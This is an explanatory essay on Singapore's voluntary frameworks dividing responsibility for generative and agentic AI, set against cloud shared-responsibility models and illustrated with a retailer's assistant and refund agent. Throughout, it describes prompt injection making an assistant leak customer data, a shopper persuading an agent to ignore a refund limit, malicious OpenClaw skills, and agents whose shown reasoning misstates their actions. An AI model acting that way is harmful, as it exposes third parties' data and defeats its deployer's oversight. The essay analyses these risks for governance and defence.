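# Singapore's governance frameworks on shared responsibility for generative and agentic AI

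## Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks and the cloud model of shared responsibility

Singapore has published two voluntary frameworks on who is responsible for modern AI systems. The first, from May 2024, covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other media. The second, published in January 2026 and revised in May 2026, covers AI agents, which are software that uses such a model to plan and take actions over several steps, such as changing a customer record or making a payment. Several firms are usually involved in one AI product, and both frameworks address which of them should prevent it from harming people and which should answer for any harm it causes.

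In a hypothetical case, an online retailer puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders and refunds. One company trained the language model, and another rents out the computers it runs on. A software house wrote the application, which fetches the shopper's order from the retailer's database and sends it to the model with the question. One day the assistant gives a shopper another customer's home address. The software house may have fetched too many records, or the retailer may have opened its whole customer file to the assistant. The model may have followed a shopper's instruction to ignore its rules, or the hosting company may have let data leak between its clients. The customer whose address was disclosed has dealt only with the retailer and cannot tell which of these happened.

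### The agency and its documents

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the government agency behind both voluntary frameworks. Under the Personal Data Protection Act 2012, it is also Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), according to a footnote in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020).

IMDA worked on the 2024 framework with the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes open-source tools for testing AI. The Foundation is a not-for-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation* page, but it also has industry members. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) lists IMDA itself, IBM, Microsoft and Google among the seven "premier members" when the government launched it in June 2023. Microsoft and Google also run two of the three cloud services whose practice the Foundation soon cited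 as a precedent for AI.

The series began on 23 January 2019 with the first Model AI Governance Framework, and a second edition followed a year later. PDPC wrote the 2020 edition for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, management of models and data, and communication with customers. It expressly leaves legal liability for separate study. It also excludes firms that only install an updated version of off-the-shelf software that now includes AI.

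Most AI of that period made predictions for a particular task, so a framework could reasonably concentrate on the organisation using it. That changed with generative AI, because one model can underlie thousands of products from other firms. In June 2023 the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek, addressed this in a discussion paper, *Generative AI*. They wrote that software developers broadly agree that each party should be responsible for faults in its own module, but that faults in an AI application are hard to trace to one module because they may come from the way the model and the code built on it interact. As "a first step", they suggested that policymakers and developers work out a shared responsibility framework together, and they pointed to Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as firms that already had one.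 They considered the cloud industry a useful comparison partly because, like generative AI, it has a few large suppliers and many small customers.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released a draft framework for consultation on 16 January 2024. Lawyers writing for the blog Data Protection Report found it "more of a discussion paper", with no specific practices for a firm to adopt. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), a law firm's note, dates the launch of the final version to 30 May 2024. The final text, the Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, has nine "dimensions", starting with accountability and including training data and incident reporting. Its accountability chapter is nearly word for word the same as the draft chapter archived in AGORA's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024),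 so the lawyers' description still fits that chapter.

The framework for agents has a somewhat different origin. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), traces it to the 2020 framework, as does the current text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), version 1.5, which IMDA revised after feedback from more than 60 companies. Like the 2020 edition, the agentic framework is a guide for organisations that deploy AI, whereas the 2024 framework calls on everyone from policymakers to the public to do their part. IMDA intends the agentic guide both for organisations that build their own agents and for those that buy them from someone else.

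### What "voluntary" means

A "model framework" in Singapore is a set of recommended practices that an organisation may adopt, adapt or ignore. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) describes the first one as "not legally binding". A firm commits no offence by disregarding such a framework, and the framework itself gives people harmed by the firm's AI no right to sue. The 2024 text "requires" all stakeholders to play their part, but this expresses a hope rather than a legal duty.

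PDPC warned in 2020 that adopting the framework would not exempt anyone from existing laws, and that organisations remain responsible for the quality and safety of their products whether or not they use AI. Firms do have a practical incentive to follow the framework, because doing so will make it easier to demonstrate sound practices under the data protection act. This probably matters to compliance departments, since IMDA and PDPC are the same body.

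Compliance is also voluntary for agents, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to the lawyers' summary in Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. MDDI has told Parliament, for example, that employers using AI must still meet the fair-employment requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and that police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams that rely on AI. In another reply, MDDI described many of the risks from agents as extensions of existing ones, to which current rules already apply, but said it was reviewing how to strengthen those rules for more autonomous systems. IMDA treats the question of who pays compensation separately, in a discussion paper on civil liability issued on the same day as version 1.5, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility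 for AI agents* (2026).

Members of Parliament have pressed the government on how long guidance will be enough. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors; MDDI (2026) began its written answer by describing the framework as guidance. By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, Teo said in CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, told Parliament on 4 November that work on safeguards and standards for agents was under way with industry, regulators and foreign partners.

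### The parties in the chain

The names for the parties have changed from one document to the next, and so have the distinctions between them. In 2020 PDPC used three names: "AI solution providers" develop products that use AI, "organisations" deploy them, and "individuals" receive or buy the result. In the retailer's case, these are the software house, the retailer and the shopper. PDPC had no separate name for the company that trained the underlying model for others to build on.

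The 2024 framework names the **model developer** and the **cloud service provider**, which often hosts the application. It calls everyone between the model and the public the **application deployer**. In a footnote, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA acknowledge that one firm may build an application and another offer it to users, but they merge the two "for simplicity". The software house and the retailer, who might well blame each other for the leaked address, are therefore both application deployers. In the agentic framework, IMDA separates them, making the software house the **system provider** and the retailer the **deployer**, and adds further roles. A deployer is any organisation that puts an agent to use. One firm can hold several roles, so a retailer that wrote its own assistant would be both system provider and deployer. The **end user** is anyone who interacts with the system or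 uses it at work, such as a shopper or a member of the retailer's staff.

### How cloud providers divide security with their customers

A firm that keeps its computers in its own building has to secure all of it, from the door locks to the passwords. When it rents computing from a cloud provider, the provider takes over some of that work. A shared responsibility model is the provider's published list of which security tasks it handles and which remain with the customer. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to the provider and security "in" the cloud to the customer.

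Where the line falls depends on what the customer rents.

AWS gives its rented-server service, EC2, as an example of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). AWS is responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits one physical computer into many virtual ones. The customer installs and patches the operating system on its virtual machine, secures the applications it runs there, and configures the firewall.

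With a managed platform (platform as a service, or PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system. Similarly, for its file storage service, S3, AWS operates everything up to and including the storage software. The customer decides how to classify and encrypt its data and who can read it.

With software as a service (SaaS), such as web-based email, the provider also runs the application. But according to Microsoft, the customer remains responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access management under every arrangement.

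Some duties fall on both sides, each for its own layer. AWS patches the infrastructure, the customer patches its own operating system and applications, and each trains its own employees. The customer inherits other protections, such as the physical security of the data centre, and can use AWS's compliance documents when it checks whether its controls as a whole are adequate. The division of duties depends on these documents because the customer cannot inspect the data centre itself. The 2023 discussion paper proposes a counterpart for AI called "nutrition labels", which are standard disclosures about a model's training data, limits and test results.

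Suppose the retailer keeps its invoices in an S3 "bucket", a storage folder with its own access settings. An employee sets the bucket to public, and a stranger downloads the invoices. AWS's hardware and storage software worked as designed, since the settings allowed the download. The customer is responsible for permissions, so the failure is the retailer's. If the stranger had got into a private bucket through a flaw in the storage software, the failure would have been AWS's.

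The case is easy because a single setting caused the leak, only the retailer could change it, and both firms could have read in advance that this was the retailer's job. Contracts and law determine what the retailer owes the people named in the invoices, but the division of responsibility gives any later dispute a starting point. The assistant that disclosed an address is a harder case because no identifiable setting in the model makes it reveal other customers' data, and the same model may behave well in one application and badly in another.

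### Microsoft's version for AI

Microsoft has extended its shared responsibility model for cloud services to AI, and the 2024 framework cites this as an early example of the approach it recommends. Microsoft's page, as of mid-2026, divides an AI product into three layers. The *AI platform* is the model and the systems that run it. The *AI application* is the service people see and the data sources and plugins connected to it. *AI usage* covers what people do with the product, including who may use it and under what policy. Microsoft explains that security duties generally belong to whoever performs the tasks in a layer, though a provider may let its customer configure some controls.

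As with ordinary cloud services, the customer is responsible for less when it buys more of the product ready-made. The table applies the three arrangements to the retailer. It is based on a Microsoft e-book that sets out the division of responsibility and on Microsoft's compliance documentation, which describes the company's own share in more detail.

| Arrangement | What the retailer does | Microsoft's share | The retailer's share |
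|---|---|---|---|
| Own model on rented infrastructure (IaaS) | Runs a model it has built on Azure's machines | The infrastructure | The model, the data and the application |
| Model as a managed service (PaaS) | Builds its assistant on a model that Azure hosts | The platform and its built-in controls; part of model design, tuning and integration | The custom application and its use; the rest of design, tuning and integration |
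| Finished product (SaaS) | Gives its staff Microsoft's Copilot for drafting replies | The full application stack, including plugins and safety systems | How staff use it, and the data they put in or generate |

Microsoft advises organisations to start with a finished product, the bottom row, and move up only if it cannot meet their needs. It reserves training a custom model for those with deep expertise. This is sensible security advice for a small retailer, but Microsoft is also recommending its own products, and customers who follow the advice depend on safeguards they did not design.

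The retailer's assistant belongs in the middle row, where the division is less definite. Suppose the address leaked because a shopper typed an instruction that overrode the assistant's rules, an attack called prompt injection. On its AI page, Microsoft asks for a safety system at the platform layer to filter harmful inputs, including attempts to "jailbreak" the model, and a second one at the application layer to inspect what goes into the prompt. Yet on its general cloud page, Microsoft now assigns "mitigating prompt injection risks" to the customer and keeps for itself the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and "platform-level safeguards". One can reconcile the two pages by treating prompt injection as a shared duty, like patching. But with patching, each side updates its own software, whereas here both sides filter the same input, and the published division does not settle whose filter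 should have caught an attack that gets through both.

The usage layer is also hard to apply to products for the public. Microsoft observes that people who type to a generative model have much more influence over its output than users of ordinary software have over theirs, and concludes that organisations should update their acceptable-use policies and educate their users. A retailer can do that with employees who use Copilot, but it can hardly train every shopper who uses its chat assistant, and some shoppers will try to break the assistant. Whoever built the application must therefore handle much of what the usage layer would otherwise cover.

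Microsoft's page also has no separate treatment of software that acts on its own. It mentions plugins and connections to other AI applications, but the system it describes takes in a prompt and returns a response. The page also covers only security. Its division of duties can help locate the responsible layer if the assistant leaks an address, but it offers little if the assistant invents a refund policy and a shopper relies on it, because no attacker was involved and no protection failed. The 2024 framework calls the cloud providers' work on AI a good start and proposes a similar approach to safety concerns beyond security.

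## How the 2024 generative AI framework divides responsibility

The nine dimensions of the 2024 framework are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good. The framework divides responsibility mainly in its accountability chapter, which is about two pages long. The chapter first covers the duties firms should take on before anything goes wrong (ex ante), then redress for users afterwards (ex post).

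### Responsibility follows control

The framework recommends assigning responsibility before any harm occurs, according to what each party can control, "so that the able party takes necessary action to protect end-users", as the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA put it. It would protect nobody to make the retailer's software house responsible for retraining another company's model, or to make that company responsible for closing a customer file that the retailer has left open, because neither is able to do so.

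IMDA and the Foundation look to the cloud industry for a way to apply this rule, because cloud firms publish lists that set out each party's duties in advance. They propose extending such lists beyond security, which in the retailer's case could cover abusive replies and invented refund policies. Cloud firms have moved at different speeds on AI. AWS, one of the three that the framework cites, had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by late May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

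IMDA and the Foundation think model developers should lead this work because they know most about "their own models and how they are deployed". The claim about deployment is doubtful. BSA (2024), a trade association for business software companies whose members include Microsoft and AWS, agreed in its response to the draft that developers were well placed to lead. But it argued that they know too little about how others deploy their models to carry most of the responsibilities. If a deployer turns a system meant for ordinary uses into a high-risk one, BSA wants the deployer to manage that risk. This would apply to the retailer if it let its order assistant decide which shoppers may buy on credit. The argument suits companies that supply AI to others, but it also follows from the control rule. The final text still keeps the draft's sentence about developers' knowledge.

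The chapter has no list of controls like those the cloud providers publish. In footnote 11, IMDA and the Foundation write that the details of the allocation "are key and will need to be worked out gradually". They set no deadline and name nobody to settle disagreements. RSIS's *Singapore's Proposal on Global Generative AI Governance* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, presents shared accountability as one of the draft's concrete policy recommendations. Calling it concrete seems generous, since a firm could read the chapter closely and still not know which controls it should operate.

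### Closed, open-source and open-weight models

The division also has to vary with the type of model, because deployers have more control over some models than others. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, and customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer does not release the training code or data. The framework's examples include Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. IMDA and the Foundation reserve the term "open-source" for models whose developers release everything needed to retrain them from scratch, including the original dataset. They describe Dolly and BLOOMZ as closer to that standard but not fully open.

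The framework derives only one concrete duty from these differences, which is that deployers of open models should download them from reputable platforms to reduce the risk of a tampered copy. This duty is useful but narrow, because a deployer could meet it with an authentic copy of a badly trained model. CCIA (2024), a trade association of communications and technology companies, objected that "reputable" is subjective, that rivalry between countries would influence the judgement, and that any criteria could become a certification requirement in practice. The duty concerns the site that hosts the download, but CCIA partly reads it as concerning the reputation of the model's developer, in which case the objection would be stronger. A deployer can assess whether a site guards against tampering without judging the country a model comes from. The final text keeps the duty and still does not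 define "reputable".

CCIA also called the definition of open source too rigid, partly because some developers train on data that they are allowed to use but not share. It proposed a broader definition that would make a separate category for open weights unnecessary. However, the distinction is worth keeping for dividing responsibility, because a deployer with only the weights could not search the original dataset for the cause of a fault.

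The framework contains no worked example. The table below illustrates its control rule with two versions of the retailer's assistant, one built on a closed model and the other on an open-weight model that the software house runs on rented machines.

| Who controls | Closed model through an API | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer | Model developer, before release |
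| Weights | Model developer, which can update or withdraw the model | Software house, which holds its own copy |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) | Model developer; the software house only through tools the developer offers | Software house |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Model developer on its own service; software house in the application | Software house |
| Access | Model developer decides who may call the model; software house and retailer decide who may use the assistant and which records it can reach | Software house and retailer |

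Suppose again that a shopper uses prompt injection to obtain another customer's address. With the closed model, the developer can protect all its customers at once by retraining the model or adding a filter against the attack. If the software house has downloaded the model instead, the developer can publish an improved version but cannot install it for the software house, which may not even hear of it. The software house therefore has to do more of the work of keeping the model safe, though it may have far less expertise. In both cases, restricting the application to the logged-in shopper's records is a strong protection. The software house and the retailer control this restriction whichever model they use, so they remain responsible for it even with a closed model.

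With the downloaded model, the software house or the retailer is responsible for almost everything. The 2024 framework merges their roles, so it gives them no way to divide these duties.

### Redress after harm

AI Verify Foundation and IMDA expect shared responsibility models to make redress clearer, but they accept that no allocation will cover every case. They therefore suggest further measures to protect users, starting with indemnity and insurance.

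Some model developers already offer indemnities, which are promises to bear another firm's losses, for certain third-party copyright claims. The framework lists Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as examples. If the retailer's assistant reproduced protected text and the owner sued the retailer, an indemnity could shift the cost to the developer. IMDA and the Foundation infer that these developers "implicitly acknowledge their responsibility" for their training data and for how people use their models. This is reasonable for training data, which the developer selected, but a promise about copyright is weaker evidence that a developer accepts responsibility for use in general. The indemnity also protects the retailer rather than the shopper, so it would not help her if her address leaked.

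The framework does not specify who should buy insurance. Law firm Linklaters' summary, *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI 2024*, treats indemnities and insurance as matters for organisations and updating laws as a recommendation to government. CCIA considered indemnities and insurance premature because the industry's roles had not settled and nobody had studied the risks extensively. Limited evidence about risk does make insurance hard to price, but unsettled roles also make it more valuable to the person harmed, who would otherwise have to wait while the firms argue over responsibility.

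Where responsibility for a harm is harder to assign, IMDA and the Foundation suggest more flexible laws, so that people who use AI are protected much as users of physical products are. They cite two European Union proposals, the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive, which aimed to make it easier for users to prove that an AI product had caused damage. CCIA wanted the reference removed because neither was yet law. The final version keeps it and presents adoption as slightly more likely than the draft did. AGORA's copy of the draft introduces the directives' effects with "If adopted", but the final version drops those words and calls the product liability proposal "soon-to-be approved".

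The framework's last suggestion is no-fault insurance, for problems that nothing else covers. It pays for a loss without anyone having to establish who caused it, as happens with some motor accident claims in the United States. It would suit the shopper, who cannot see what went wrong inside the chain. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, a study of Singapore's AI policy, find the idea interesting, but the framework gives it only a sentence and a footnote recommending further study. Such a study would have to settle who pays the premiums and how to keep firms careful when the insurer pays regardless of fault.

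### Duties in the other chapters

The other chapters contain more specific duties, though they do not always identify which firm owes them. On data, "AI developers" should control the quality of their datasets, for example by labelling them consistently and removing inappropriate content. Model developers and application deployers are both responsible for safety practices. IMDA and the Foundation let them choose the measures but give examples, which divide fairly naturally between the two under the control rule. The developer can train its model further on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The deployer can assess the risks of its particular use and connect the model to trusted documents, so that the retailer's assistant looks up the refund policy instead of guessing. Either can filter inputs and outputs.

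Both parties also have a role in disclosure. IMDA and the Foundation propose a "food label" for each model, much like the "nutrition labels" of the 2023 discussion paper. It may cover:

- the types of training data and how the developer processed them
- the computing infrastructure used for training and, where possible, its environmental impact
- the main results of evaluations
- safety measures
- known risks and limitations
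- the intended use
- the protection of users' data

In the retailer's case, only the model developer could supply facts about the model's training. The software house could describe the assistant's intended use and its own tests, and the retailer could explain what happens to shoppers' data. The framework leaves it to the industry to agree on a minimum level of disclosure, possibly with help from governments or third parties, and allows firms to protect proprietary information. It also calls for greater transparency to government about high-risk models. The final version also describes the label as a baseline for all models, suggests that developers of advanced or customised models might disclose more, and adds protection against the theft of sensitive data to the examples of safety measures.

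ACCA's *Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), an accountancy body's response written mainly from the deployers' side, supported the idea but warned that labels would need to be sector-specific to be useful. In the retailer's case, a general score for factual accuracy would not show how well the assistant handles refunds, and no label on the model can cover a database connection that the software house built afterwards.

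A label can also report good results from inadequate tests. Developers commonly test a model on fixed sets of questions (benchmarking) or have people try to make it misbehave (red teaming), but IMDA and the Foundation write that both methods "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. They expect deployers to concentrate on tests for their own field. For the software house, that would mean checking whether one shopper can extract another's records. ACCA added that testers need to agree on what to test as well as how. Otherwise, the parties may later disagree about which systems, data and human steps someone should have checked.

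The reporting duties apply before and after an incident. "AI developers" should give outside researchers a way to report safety flaws, then take time to fix and publish them; the usual period for software is 90 days. The final version adds that they should monitor their systems to detect malfunctions before users do. "Organisations" should have an internal process for reporting incidents and, depending on the severity, may need to notify the government and the public. The framework does not define what counts as severe. It is also unclear whether the software house is an "AI developer" here, since the accountability chapter refers to model developers and application deployers instead. That chapter also names cloud service providers as responsible, but the chapters on safety and reporting give them no specific duty.

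Users have few duties. CCIA complained that the draft did not hold people accountable for misusing AI, which developers may be unable to prevent. The final version has a footnote mentioning that users have separate responsibilities, such as following the terms of use, probably in response to such comments. The definition of open source, which CCIA cites as note 7 of the draft, is note 9 in the final text, so two notes may have been added before it.

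### Objections to the cloud comparison

Cloud layers have fairly clear boundaries because each layer does a separate job. A language model's reply, however, depends jointly on its training, the instructions and records the application puts into the prompt, and the user's words. Suppose the assistant tells a shopper that she has 60 days to return a pair of shoes when the limit is 30. The model may tend to guess when it lacks information, the software house may have left the policy out of the prompt, and the shopper may have asked a question that assumed 60 days. If changing any one of these would have prevented the error, three parties had some control over it, and the control rule does not rank them.

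*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), which discusses AI supply chains in general, argues that responsibility is harder to divide for general-purpose AI because the lines between firms are often blurry. It also points out that the developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm than the developer of a system for one task.

Control and knowledge may also lie with different parties. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand best how they will use a system and what would happen if it failed, but they may not know of weaknesses that firms further up the supply chain have found. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues on an "accountability horizon", where a firm can see little of the chain beyond the companies it contracts with. The framework partly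 addresses this, since labels carry information from developers to deployers and vulnerability reports can carry it back. However, a developer would not learn from either that a retailer had begun to use its model for credit decisions.

Letting suppliers lead the division of responsibility also carries a risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who lack practical control. A developer that drafts the division has a reason to do the same to its customers. Even a division that accurately reflects who controls what may leave the duty with a firm that cannot pay for the damage. For example, a small software company that downloads a model controls nearly everything about it, but one serious data leak could bankrupt the company.

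The best defence of the framework is that it presents the cloud model only as a starting point. IMDA and the Foundation expect the details to develop gradually, as they did in the cloud industry, and they suggest insurance and changes in the law for cases the division of responsibility cannot handle. Joint causes also interfere less with assigning preventive work than with assigning blame, because several firms can each have a duty to prevent the same harm.

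CoSAI has since outlined a more detailed division. It separates an AI system into five layers and then into components, with one accountable party for each. In one of its examples, which is close to the retailer's case, a prompt injection attack makes a customer-facing chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider must keep its clients' systems separate, and the application developer must supply guardrails and limit access to data. The deploying organisation must classify its data, decide what the chatbot may reach and have procedures for responding to incidents. After a leak, the four parties can use this division to ask which controls failed and who must repair them.

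Even this division is less definite in places than CoSAI's principle of a single accountable party suggests. CoSAI's summary table marks the role of a customer who builds on a managed platform as "shared" in three of the five layers. If the customer runs the model on rented infrastructure, the table marks even the model-provider layer as "customer-owned". That layer includes the governance of training data, so a retailer running a downloaded model would be accountable for data it had never seen. CoSAI's example also assigns responsibility for repairs but not for compensation, so the shopper would still not know which of the four firms, if any, owed her money.

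## How the 2026 agentic AI framework divides responsibility

Suppose the retailer replaces its assistant with an agent that can issue refunds. A shopper complains that her shoes arrived damaged. The agent looks up her order, reads the refund policy, decides what the retailer owes her, sends an instruction to the payment system and emails her a confirmation. When the old assistant misstated the policy, staff could correct the error before any money moved, but the agent may pay the wrong amount before anyone notices.

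IMDA considers the risks familiar, because agents inherit the faults of ordinary software and language models. How much damage an agent can do depends largely on its "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its "autonomy", how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that chooses each step as it goes can take a route that nobody planned or tested. An early mistake can also spread, as when an agent invents an inventory figure that later steps use to reorder goods.

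Each action also involves more firms. The refund depends on a model, the software house's application and a payment tool that another company may host. Several agents may also take part, and they can work against each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents could be working as their builders intended, in which case the fault would lie in their combination.

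### Accountability and the value chain

IMDA organises its advice into four "dimensions":

- assess and bound the risks upfront
- make humans meaningfully accountable
- implement technical controls and processes
- enable end-user responsibility

Section 2.2.1 of the framework divides responsibility between firms, starting with the deployer. IMDA writes that, as deployers, "organisations and humans remain accountable for the decisions and actions of agents". Ministers have since taken the same position. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a senior minister of state urged companies to "take appropriate care and responsibility" when deploying agents. A month later, Jasmin Lau told Parliament that agents "cannot answer for us", AsiaOne reported.

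IMDA does not define "accountable". In context, the term seems to mean that the deployer must be able to supervise the agent, explain what it did and give people someone to complain to. The law determines whether the deployer must also pay for a loss.

IMDA then sets out a value chain, which it changed after the first round of feedback from companies. Version 1.0 used a single role, the "agentic AI system provider", for firms that supplied either a platform for building agents or a finished agent. Version 1.5 separates the platform provider from the system provider. This is sensible because a platform provider sells to many builders and may not know that one of them is making a refund agent, whereas the software house designed its agent for that purpose. The other roles are the model developer, the tooling provider (which supplies connections to outside systems), the deployer and the end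 user. Section 2.2.1 is the same in the 20 May 2026 text and the 5 June update, which mainly added a case study from the drug company MSD.

The framework names new roles but does not give each one its own duties. IMDA addresses its advice to deploying organisations as a whole and does not sort it by who can carry it out. For example, it recommends that tools accept only strictly formatted inputs, which the software house can arrange but the retailer probably cannot. A retailer that buys its agent therefore still has to work out for itself which duties it should pass to its supplier.

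The framework's chain also leaves out affected third parties, since it ends with the end user. IMDA's separate discussion paper on liability uses a longer chain of nine actors, listed in a summary by the consultancy Access Partnership, and the ninth is "impacted third parties". If the agent gives one shopper another customer's address, that customer is a third party because she took no part in the conversation.

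### Duties inside the deploying organisation

IMDA suggests dividing the work inside an organisation among four groups. Senior decision makers set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on agents' access to data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set baseline safeguards and test the system for weaknesses by attacking it. Users follow the usage policies, attend training and report faults promptly.

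PwC Singapore's division is more specific. The firm built a system of three agents that drafts research and analysis for internal reports, and it assigns responsibility for the system to four roles:

- The *use case owner* confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight.
- The *technology risk management team* helps to assess the risks and advises on controls, such as access rights.
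- The *AI Factory*, PwC's development team, builds and maintains the system, and watches for changes in the underlying model.
- *End users and subject specialists* check each draft and approve it before anyone relies on it.

The use case owner is a useful addition to IMDA's list, because a board is too remote to supervise one application and a product team has an interest in seeing its own product used. PwC also has the AI Factory handle model updates, which an ordinary user might not notice. The case is fairly easy, however, because the system writes drafts for colleagues who know the subject, and a bad draft can cause harm only after a specialist approves it. PwC built the application itself, so the case does not show how to divide duties with the supplier of a finished agent.

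### Limits on tools and permissions

A deployer controls its agent most directly by deciding what the agent can do. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, writing a fixed procedure for it where the work allows, and preparing a way to take it offline if it malfunctions. It prefers limits enforced by the surrounding system to instructions given to the model. For example, a persuasive shopper may talk the retailer's agent into ignoring an instruction never to refund more than $100, but the refund will still fail if the payment tool rejects larger amounts. IMDA also says that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

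Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, applied this approach to its own IT requests. Before the agent went live, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
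| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the request with the user; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of software into live use | Nothing; humans do the work |

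Even a small firm could copy the scoring in a spreadsheet. But Dayos may be too optimistic in describing its first tier as fully reversible. It can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the first reset to an impostor, he may have read confidential files by the next audit. A deployer therefore needs to ask whether it could undo the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. The case study includes Dayos's licence savings ($121,000 a year) but no error rate for the agent, so it is hard to judge whether 60% is a prudent share to automate.

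### Keeping human approval effective

For actions that remain risky, IMDA asks deployers to set checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice the normal length. Users may add their own checkpoints.

Government texts differ on how strictly human review is required. MDDI told Parliament in May 2026 that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications, so on a literal reading staff would have to approve every refund and every email the agent sends. That would remove most of the reason for having the agent. Elsewhere, IMDA describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, and accepts that continuous oversight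 of every workflow is impractical at scale. A threshold seems the more workable reading, though the retailer would still have to decide how much money it is willing to lose without a check.

Checkpoints also fail if reviewers stop paying attention. People tend to over-trust a system that has usually been right, which IMDA calls "automation bias" and expects to get worse as agents improve. It recommends keeping approval requests short, stating the risk clearly, and choosing reviewers with enough expertise to judge the action. It also warns that the reasoning an agent displays may not accurately explain what it did.

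Version 1.5 adds two measurements that an organisation can track: how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections or very quick decisions may mean that people are approving requests without reading them. Very few rejections may also mean that the agent is reliable, and the retailer could tell the two apart by checking a sample of approved refunds. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA recommends that the system refuse it by default.

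### Duties towards suppliers and end users

When the agent, its model or its tools come from an outside supplier, IMDA says the deployer should also clarify in its contracts who must do what, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. Version 1.5 adds a passage on "third-party opacity", the difficulty of seeing what information a supplier's agent relies on or how it stores data. In response, the deployer should require disclosures about the agent's capabilities and data handling. It should also ask for security features such as login keys that give access to only certain functions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of every tool the agent uses.

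IMDA anticipates that some suppliers will not provide all this. The deployer should then find an alternative or narrow the use, for example by keeping the agent away from sensitive data. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. In each case, IMDA expects the deployer to adjust and asks nothing of the supplier directly.

Duties towards end users depend on who the users are. People who deal with an agent from outside an organisation, such as a retailer's customers, mainly need information. The retailer should tell them at the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it is authorised to do and how it uses their data, and should name a human contact. Employees who use agents in their own work also need training in how agents typically fail. IMDA wants them to keep their basic skills so that someone can still do the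 job manually when the agent breaks down.

End users have some responsibility too. IMDA suggests that a deployer might ask them to double-check everything the agent tells them. This is reasonable for an accountant reviewing a draft, but a shopper usually asks a retailer's agent about the refund policy because she does not know it. If the retailer used that request to excuse wrong answers, it would shift responsibility to the person with the least control.

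### OpenClaw, an agent without a supplier to bargain with

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that anyone can download and use as a personal assistant through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project and spread quickly after its release in November 2025. Those who deploy it have no contract in which a supplier promises particular safeguards.

OpenClaw's default settings are permissive. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), the agent inherits the privileges of whoever installs it, so it can open any file that person can unless the user isolates it. In a shared chat channel, it may follow instructions from anyone present. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and more than ten critical. Other users also write add-ons for it, called "skills", and by mid-February a security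 company had found 824 malicious ones on the main marketplace.

IMDA tells users to be "prepared to implement appropriate guardrails themselves". It advises them to keep OpenClaw away from critical systems and sensitive data, and to run it on a separate device or cloud machine. They should use several narrow agents instead of a single all-powerful one, and enforce approvals through the system rather than the prompt, because the agent may "forget" a prompt instruction. They should also keep the controls for switching off the agent where it cannot change them. IMDA accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be useful, but wants users to accept that risk deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting.

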